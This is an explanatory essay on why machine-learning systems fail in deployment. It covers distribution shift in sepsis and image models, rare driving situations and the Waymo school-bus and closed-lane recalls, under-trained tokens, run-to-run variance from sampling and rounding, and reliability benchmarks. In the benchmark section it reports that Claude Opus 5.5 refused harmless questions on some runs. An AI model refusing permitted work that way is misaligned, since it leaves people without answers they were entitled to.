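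The arrival of COVID-19 changed the inputs to a sepsis model within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The total number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The increase shows that the inputs changed, but it does not show that the model became less accurate, because the study did not measure accuracy and the remaining patients were sicker after hospitals cancelled routine operations.

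In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In a study of 227,091 encounters by Wong, Currey and colleagues, it beat the original at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the alert threshold that would catch 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss too many cases or raise too many false alarms. Even at each site's own threshold, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

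Two other studies of the second version suggest caution in comparing any of these figures with the original 0.63. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, obtained an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 from the same scores for the same 198,494 encounters, depending only on how they defined sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. The gaps that these choices of method produced are as large as many that people attribute to shift.

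Dutta and colleagues found no decline, but their study lasted only five and a half months. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a different sepsis model over a longer gap, training it on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applying it to those from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 later patients, 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have at its earlier error rates. That decline is modest for nearly a decade, but it would mean many additional errors in a large hospital.

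### Artificial damage and natural change

Researchers often blur, pixelate or add artificial snow to test images instead of waiting for natural changes in the data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether models that perform well on such altered images also perform well on naturally changed ones.

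One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. People do about as well on the new photographs as on the old ones, but the models did worse. A model's old score predicted its new score almost perfectly, so a better model usually did better on both. To avoid mistaking general accuracy for robustness, Taori and colleagues defined

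effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the standard test score

Suppose ordinary models that score 80 per cent on the standard test typically score 68 per cent on the new photographs. A model that scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 71 per cent on the new photographs has an effective robustness of three percentage points, the amount by which it exceeds the typical score.

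Many special training methods gave effective robustness to artificial damage. But across the models trained in non-standard ways, this robustness correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and resistance to small attacks had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). In one partial exception, adversarially trained models were steadier across neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. This steadiness was of little use, however, because in one of the two video collections they were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than the models they were built from.

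Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, a model trained on a company's collection of 300 million images, accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection had no effective robustness.

### Measurements on language models

These image models are now outdated, and language models train on far broader data. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on material from different years and grouped the scores by year. Both versions did worse on more recent papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on more recent articles when answering questions about news. Averaging over all years would have hidden both trends.

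The result is weaker evidence of harm from shift than it may seem. The news articles end in 2020, long before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, so events after training can't explain the improvement. Later questions may be easier, and later citations may be harder to guess. The experiment does show that the accuracy of a recent, broadly trained model still depends on the period its inputs come from.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how changes in what people ask affect language models. They fine-tuned three smaller open models on parts of a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. Each comparison used two copies of a model, one trained on requests that matched the test and the other on requests from an earlier period, another group of users or another place. GPT-4o judged which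 answer was better. The mismatched copy lost 73 per cent of comparisons on average, and 88 per cent when the mismatch was between user groups. In one milder case, a copy trained on the first four months of requests lost 53 per cent of comparisons on requests from month seven and tied 15 per cent.

An answer can lose because it is slightly less complete, so these percentages are not falls in accuracy, and most of the losing answers may have been harmless. The experiment also used small models with specialized training, so its results apply more to a customer-service assistant with a narrow group of users than to the largest general models.

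### Whether scale removes the problem

The argument for scale is that a big enough training set leaves few inputs unfamiliar, and some of the evidence supports it. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model that had first been trained on 300 million images. It classified 55.5 per cent of the pixelated images correctly, against 19.7 per cent for ResNet-50, and 52 per cent of photographs of objects in unusual settings, against 26 per cent. In the example of the older scanner, a similar improvement would raise the model's 60 per cent accuracy on that scanner's images. If it rose to 90 per cent, overall accuracy would be 97.2 per cent instead of 91.2 when those scans grew to a fifth of the total.

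The larger model was still underspecified, however. The standard deviation in accuracy across its copies was 0.09 points on ordinary images. On low-contrast images it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ResNet-50 copies.

Models for tables of data, such as loan or health records, show similarly mixed results. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) tested training sets of up to about ten million examples and found that recent models kept improving with more data, even under natural shift. But the gains depended increasingly on the validation data, which developers use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. If the validation data came from the old distribution, extra training data helped less on the new one. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared nine models trained in advance on many tables. Those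 trained on real tables were more accurate after a shift than those trained only on synthetic ones, but both groups lost about the same amount of accuracy. The kind of shift mattered more than the choice of model, but there were only three datasets, one for each kind, so it is hard to tell whether the kind of shift or the particular dataset made the difference.

Scale also makes robustness harder to measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data. A developer who has trained on much of the public web will struggle to find a public test that is new to the model.

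Scale therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. It helps most with covariate shift, where broader data can cover the new inputs in advance. Under label shift, a hospital mainly needs to know its current rate of sepsis, which it can't learn from more records collected elsewhere. Under concept shift, even a large amount of text written before an election can't show who won. A language model with a search tool can look up the winner, provided the tool doesn't return documents from before the election.

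A model's performance can also drop as its training data ages. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models on web text from single years and tested each on every other year. The models did worse the further apart the two years were, and the drop was larger when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. Developers always face the larger drop, because they train models on past data and deploy them on later data. Regular testing on fresh data at least keeps their expectations realistic. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than the average score from all earlier years did.

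## Rare situations and why fixing them one by one is slow

A model trained on this morning's data and used this afternoon would face almost no distribution shift, but it would still encounter rare inputs, such as a stop sign on a shirt. Developers often find and correct the cause of each failure as it appears. How well this works depends mostly on how many kinds of rare situation exist and how many of them a single correction covers.

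### Many kinds, few examples of each

A road scene is a combination of features, such as rain, low sun, a cyclist or a lane closed by cones. Suppose there are 20 such features, each present in a tenth of scenes independently of the others. About 3 per cent of scenes would contain exactly five of them. Since there are 15,504 ways to choose five features out of 20, any particular five would appear without the others in only about one in 500,000 scenes. A car would therefore encounter five-feature scenes regularly but rarely see the same combination twice.

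Most of these combinations need no special treatment, because a driver who can cope with rain and with cyclists can usually cope with a cyclist in the rain. The hard ones are those where one feature changes how the driver should respond to another. For example, a green light means go unless a police officer at the junction is signalling traffic to stop.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that driverless cars suffer from two difficulties that make each other worse. Driving involves so many variables that a model needs a great many examples, yet dangerous events are so scarce that almost none of the data bear on them. Training adjusts a model by averaging over examples, and the average gets noisier as the informative examples get scarcer. If a share p of n examples bears on some event, the usual statistical rule gives an estimate about that event a relative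 error of roughly

1/√(np)

Getting the error down to 10 per cent takes about 100 relevant examples. That means collecting 10,000 examples in all if the event occurs once in a hundred examples, but 100 million if it occurs once in a million. Liu and Feng identify three possible solutions: training on more rare events, building models that generalize better, and making the dangerous events less common.

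### Estimating the share nobody has met

Engineers can estimate how likely the next situation is to be of a kind they have never recorded. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague, published it in 1953.

Let p_k be the probability of kind k, and suppose a log holds n independent events. Kind k is missing from the log with probability (1 − p_k)ⁿ. The chance that the next event is of a missing kind is therefore, on average,

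Σ p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ

Kind k appears in the log exactly once with probability n p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, and dividing by n gives

Σ p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p_k in each term, which is very close to 1 for rare kinds. So

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / n

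If a fleet has logged a million events and 400 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next event is of a kind not yet logged is 400 in a million, or 0.04 per cent. In the next 10 million events, about 4,000 would be of kinds missing from the first log. The number of new kinds would be lower, because some would occur more than once. Correcting every fault that the first million events exposed would not change these figures unless the corrections also covered kinds missing from that log.

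A car may handle an event of an unseen kind safely. If it did so in 99 per cent of those 4,000 events, it would fail in 40. The estimate depends on how someone sorts events into kinds. Counting every closed lane as one kind gives a smaller estimate than counting cones by day, cones by night and cones in rain separately. It also assumes that the events are roughly independent, which they aren't when several cars drive into the same roadworks on one night.

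How fast the 0.04 per cent shrinks with further driving depends on how rare the missing kinds are. If each had a probability of one in a million, another 5 million events would leave less than 1 per cent of those kinds unseen. The decline is much slower if there are always more kinds that are rarer still. For example, if the r-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/r², a hundred times as much data would cut the unseen share only tenfold. If the fleet had also grown to handle a hundred times as many events a week, it would meet unseen kinds ten times as often as before.

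### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes the incident in its *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened its first inquiry into the matter.

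Waymo explained the cause in December 2025, when it recalled 3,067 vehicles. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the driving software includes features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and move it on. These features had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with a release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

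Waiting for a school bus and not blocking one are both sensible rules, but after a change elsewhere, the software ranked them wrongly. This fault was also hard to find through ordinary driving. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, when its cars were covering about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile test drive would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing one. Not every violation leads to a citation, so violations were more frequent than this. A test that deliberately staged stopped school buses might well have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

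Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. A week later, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and wanted the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo responded to the pressure with the recall but would not suspend service, saying its fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. By late January the Austin count had reached 23. The district said the violations had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents,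 opened its own inquiry on 23 January.

One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hit, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

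In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. This could be true even if the remedy made incidents less frequent, because the period after the update was much longer than the one before it. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the 9 weeks before the update and 15 in the 50 weeks after, the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3. The actual numbers are not public because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

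Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. If it is right, the eventual result was good, but it took several months after the first remedy, even though every American driver learns about this situation before getting a licence.

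### Closed lanes and hand signals

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the behaviour to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is another case of ranking two reasonable aims wrongly.

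Waymo made a broader fix than correcting for one ramp or one pattern of cones. It improved how its software recognizes construction zones, changed the ranking, and made the cars slow down whenever they might be in one of these zones. It also gave remote workers more scope to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the next recall. Waymo cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. Another car tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide. When it issued the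 recall in November, Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed-lane fault. The recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles.

A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Waymo had already corrected this fault. Officers direct traffic by hand at large events, after accidents and when traffic lights fail, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, lists some questions a car then faces, such as what to do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer.

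Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites alongside the recalls. This is the company's own comparison, but it doesn't conflict with the recalls, because it averages over all driving, most of which is routine, and none of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall added a crash to it. A car can be much safer than a human driver on an average mile and still handle a rolling roadblock much worse. A road worker might reasonably care more about such failures than a passenger would.

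### Words a language model has hardly read

In language models, the counterpart to a rare road scene is a rare token, which is much easier to count. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Before the model is trained, a separate program builds this vocabulary by merging letters and fragments that often occur together in a sample of text. The model stores a list of adjustable numbers for each token, and these become meaningful through training on passages that contain the token.

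If the sample used to build the vocabulary contains material that the developers later leave out of the training data, some tokens will almost never appear in training. The numbers that represent those tokens then stay close to their random starting values. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that someone could type in good faith, and it answered with the word "distribute".

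Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They looked for tokens whose stored numbers resembled those of tokens known to be unused, then checked these candidates by asking the model to repeat them. They found badly under-trained tokens in a wide range of models, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The problem persisted in newer models. Days after the paper appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Chinese speakers soon noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from gambling and pornography sites, and that the model misunderstood some of them.

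A developer can test all 200,000 tokens in a vocabulary one at a time with little computation, and building the vocabulary from the same data as the model prevents most of these failures. Developers can't test road scenes this way because nobody has a complete list of them. Exhaustive testing is also impractical much beyond single tokens, since 200,000 tokens form 40 billion ordered pairs, and a request usually contains many more than two tokens.

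### Whether patching ever converges

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing problems as they come up can't deal with a long tail at all. Its example is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. The insurer pays a claim of around N million dollars every N^1.5 months, which means around $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once a decade. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire, and it eventually eliminates 95 per cent of fires. The essay holds that the company's expected profit is still minus infinity, as it was before, because all of the expected loss lies in disasters that haven't happened yet.

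The average loss would be infinite only if the tail were heavier than those figures suggest. A $5 million claim once a year costs $5 million a year on average, and a $25 million claim once a decade costs $2.5 million a year. The same rule gives a claim of about $113 million once a century, which costs $1.1 million a year. Each step adds about half as much as the one before, so the total is finite. For the total to be infinite under a rule of this kind, claims of at least N million dollars would have to arrive at least once every N months, however large N is. A claim of $100 million or more would then arrive about every eight years, but under the essay's rule one arrives roughly every 80 years.

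A commenter on the essay pointed out that losses are also limited, since an insurer can never owe more than the value of everything it insures, and the essay's author agreed that severity is bounded in most real cases. A bounded loss can still destroy a company. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real stock market, and 45 minutes later the firm was effectively finished. The essay's author, then an intern at another trading firm, recalled that everyone there already knew one bug could end the company.

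The remaining part of the argument concerns the number of possible faults. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in a new way, the essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible faults. But this figure allows repeats and counts the same six subsystems in every possible order, while the number of different sets of six is about 1.2 billion. That is still far too many to fix one by one, but a large number of possible faults need not affect a large share of driving. Another reply in the comments made this point with a more typical failure, in which a car mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The Good–Turing estimate is useful here because it measures the combined probability of the unseen kinds, however many there are.

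The argument also assumes that each correction covers only one kind of situation, and the recalls give mixed evidence on this. Waymo's school-bus update changed how the software ranked its aims, so it applied to any bus on any street. Engineers can widen a correction further with simulation, by varying the light, traffic and cone spacing in one recorded incident to make thousands of versions. This largely overcomes the curse of rarity for situations that someone has thought of. But a simulation of the driving software alone would not have included a worker in Michigan giving the wrong answer. The closed-lane incidents also recurred in October, after a June remedy meant to cover construction zones in general. It is hard to say whether that remedy failed or only reduced the rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

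Corrections can introduce new faults, which the insurance example leaves out. The school-bus behaviour appeared because a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. If one repair in ten creates a new fault of the same importance, the total still falls, but more slowly, and if nearly every repair creates one, it barely falls.

Another commenter argued that products become worth using once their failure rate drops below some threshold, which may be very low but isn't zero, and gave the large technology companies as an example. The author accepted that these companies' software is full of bugs and still valuable, but added that the companies would not have survived if one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. For driverless cars, the threshold depends on what they are compared with. Waymo's car did no worse than the five drivers who passed the same bus in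 Austin. California's regulators judged Waymo's freeway driving by what was safe for people working on the road, and stopped that driving.

A more general reply is that a system that generalizes well would need few corrections, much as a person can follow an unfamiliar instruction at a junction. The author answered that a system can be good at predicting the world and may still not do what people want in every odd case. Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police on first meeting a rolling roadblock, but expects the cars to learn such things "recall by recall".

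The claim that patching never converges is therefore too strong, but there is good evidence that it is slow. It works fastest when someone can list the situations in advance, as with tokens, or when many failures share one cause. It is slowest when the remaining kinds of situation are numerous, unrelated and individually very rare, and a growing fleet makes this worse because it encounters them more often. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

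A developer who can't wait for the corrections can limit the situations the system faces. Because of a fault, Waymo's cars might slow down for deep water on flooded roads without stopping. As an interim response, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall. Keeping the cars off freeways likewise prevents every kind of freeway failure, including those nobody has seen, but makes passengers' trips slower.

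## Ordinary inputs that fail only on some runs

Keeping cars off freeways works because engineers can name the situation to avoid. They can't name one when a familiar input succeeds on most runs and fails on a few, as when an assistant converts an invoice correctly for weeks and then swaps two lines. The input is the same each time, so the difference must come from the run.

### Sampling and rounding

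Part of the difference between runs is due to chance, because a language model draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. If the right amount has a probability of 99.6 per cent at one point in the invoice and the amount from the line below has 0.4 per cent, the assistant will copy the wrong amount about once in 250 mornings.

Services often shorten the list before drawing from it. In *top-p sampling*, the routine takes tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and ignores the rest. The threshold is typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. At 0.99, the right amount reaches the threshold alone, so the assistant never copies the wrong one, but at 0.999 the wrong amount stays on the list and can still be drawn.

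At another setting, temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. This prevents the slip in the invoice, but if the most probable token is wrong, a mistake that occurred only on some runs will occur on every run. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101.

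A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

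Rabanser and colleagues ran agents at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, but agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. They attribute such variation to rounding, batching and the order in which chips schedule work. Some of their tasks also required browsing the live web, where pages can change between runs.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Sampling and rounding make outputs vary between runs even when the software works as designed. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software also degraded some of Claude's answers to ordinary prompts, as the company explained in a postmortem that September.

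From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of the model's requests. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

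The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Most users therefore saw nothing wrong, while some got a long run of poor answers. If each message had instead had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a user would have needed to send 45 messages to have a 30 per cent chance of at least one error.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English may have seen Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of replies, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

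**A missing best token.** Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips share the job of ranking the possible next tokens. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so their results could differ on which token was most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list. In the invoice example, the chance of picking the most probable amount would have dropped from 99.6 per cent to zero.

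Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model setups, this method could pick completely wrong tokens. The same prompt might therefore succeed once and fail a moment later, and the fault also changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

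Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also blamed its reliance on noisy evaluations. If a model usually scores 80 per cent on a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 points. Sending 0.8 per cent of the questions to the wrong servers could lower the score by at most 0.8 points.

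Other obstacles were that privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations and that the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would not have found the routing error, no matter how many questions it contained.

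### Success at least once or every time

Two measures show how much a system's results vary between runs. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is useful when someone can check several answers and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running tests on several versions of the code. Pass^k matters when the system's first answer is used every time. If the success rate is 99 per cent per run, at least one success in 16 runs is practically certain, but the chance that all 16 succeed is 85 per cent.

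The same arithmetic applies to a single long task in which each step depends on the ones before. If each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of success, the whole task succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that if a model with a 1 per cent error rate carried out a plan of 5,000 steps, the chance of a correct answer at the end would be "random" (Fortune, 2025). By the same arithmetic, the chance is much lower, at less than one in a billion trillion.

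These figures assume that failures are independent, so a failure on one run or step does not change the chance of failure on the next. They also assume that errors go uncorrected and that a single one ruins the task. Sticky routing violated the first assumption, and an agent that corrects its own mistakes violates the second. If an agent repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step is 99.9 per cent, and it completes the 100-step task 90 per cent of the time.

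Independence also fails when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a system always answers 99 questions correctly and always gets the hundredth wrong. Its average accuracy is 99 per cent, and so is its pass^16, the share of questions it answers correctly 16 times in a row. A system with a 1 per cent chance of failing on each question has the same average accuracy, but its pass^16 is 85 per cent. For a given average accuracy, pass^k is lowest when all inputs have the same success rate. Comparing average accuracy with pass^k helps show whether failures come from particular inputs or from particular runs.

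### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) made this comparison with 544 prompts that are easy for people. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original (the seed) and three close variants that change details such as names, word order or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models.

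From these six runs, they calculated the chance that four runs drawn at random would all be correct. If one of the six runs fails, only five of the 15 possible groups of four avoid it, so the chance is one in three. Multiplying the results for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 drawn runs succeed. One failure among a family's 24 recorded runs therefore cuts its score from 100 to 33 per cent.

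The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single runs. They got at least one of 16 runs right in every family, but on average they got all 16 right in 85.8 per cent of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest share of families with all 16 right, at 92.4 per cent.

If every run had been equally and independently likely to fail, the five models would have averaged only about 60 per cent, so their failures must have been concentrated on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from prompts it got wrong on only some of them.

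The share of failures that depended on the run varied greatly between models. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9 per cent of prompts right at least once in four runs and 97.5 per cent right all four times, so few of its failures depended on the run. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 83.6 per cent right at least once but only 52.6 per cent right all four times. Voting over several runs could therefore help the small model considerably but would do little for GPT-6.2 Astra, which usually answers wrongly again when asked a question it has already got wrong.

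Changing a question slightly often had more effect on whether a model failed than running the same question again. Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second judge put the share at 72 per cent. Images appeared in 58 per cent of the prompts, so vision was somewhat overrepresented among the errors. Longer reasoning helped little with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its all-16 score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical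 and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on vision prompts.

Some failures were refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer harmless questions on 1.6 per cent of runs. Without those refusals and a few replies that hit the length limit, its all-16 score would have been 67.4 per cent instead of 63.0.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that models had already failed, so none of these percentages measures how often models fail in ordinary use. They kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the seed was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would be surprising. Variants were kept only if models failed them in a similar test.

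This filter removes nearly all the questions that models answer reliably. If each of the five models fails a question 1 per cent of the time, the question has an 18 per cent chance of producing a failure in 20 tries. If they fail it once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.2 per cent. But the benchmark has no long documents, tools or half-finished requests, all of which can make ordinary use harder. Six runs per prompt are also too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, so such failures call for other ways of estimating how likely a prompt is to trigger a given behaviour.

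People also made mistakes. Four people tried each seed once, without a calculator or other tools, and got 90.8 per cent of the retained seeds right. This figure overstates their accuracy, because a seed stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of the four had solved it. On all 315 candidate seeds, their accuracy was 80.3 per cent.

The best models thus did better than the human raters on a single try. The raters' 90.8 per cent and the models' 85.8 per cent are not comparable, because only the models had to get 16 answers in a row right. A person with an independent 90.8 per cent chance of being right each time would get all 16 right in only 21 per cent of families. The benchmark is better evidence that people and models fail in different areas. Across the candidate seeds, people were most accurate on vision, the models' weakest area.

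### Repeated runs of longer tasks

Agents have more opportunities to go wrong than a model answering one question. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require things like browsing the web and reading files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

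They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the tasks it gets right.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, and how seriously.

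The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages each agent's results over both benchmarks. The least accurate agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, completed 16.7 per cent of tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69. The most accurate completed 80.0 per cent and scored 0.85. The highest reliability score was 0.87, for an agent that completed 74.6 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

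The contrast looks smaller when each gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement. Between the least and most accurate agents, accuracy rose by 76 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and reliability rose by about half of its gap. Robustness had little room to rise because the weakest agent already scored 0.92. Predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.81. Consistency rose least relative to its room for improvement, from 0.72 to 0.77, so the evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is strongest for variation between runs.

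But the consistency score has a peculiarity. For outcomes, the tracker calculates it for each task as

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times scores a perfect 1, just like one that always succeeds.

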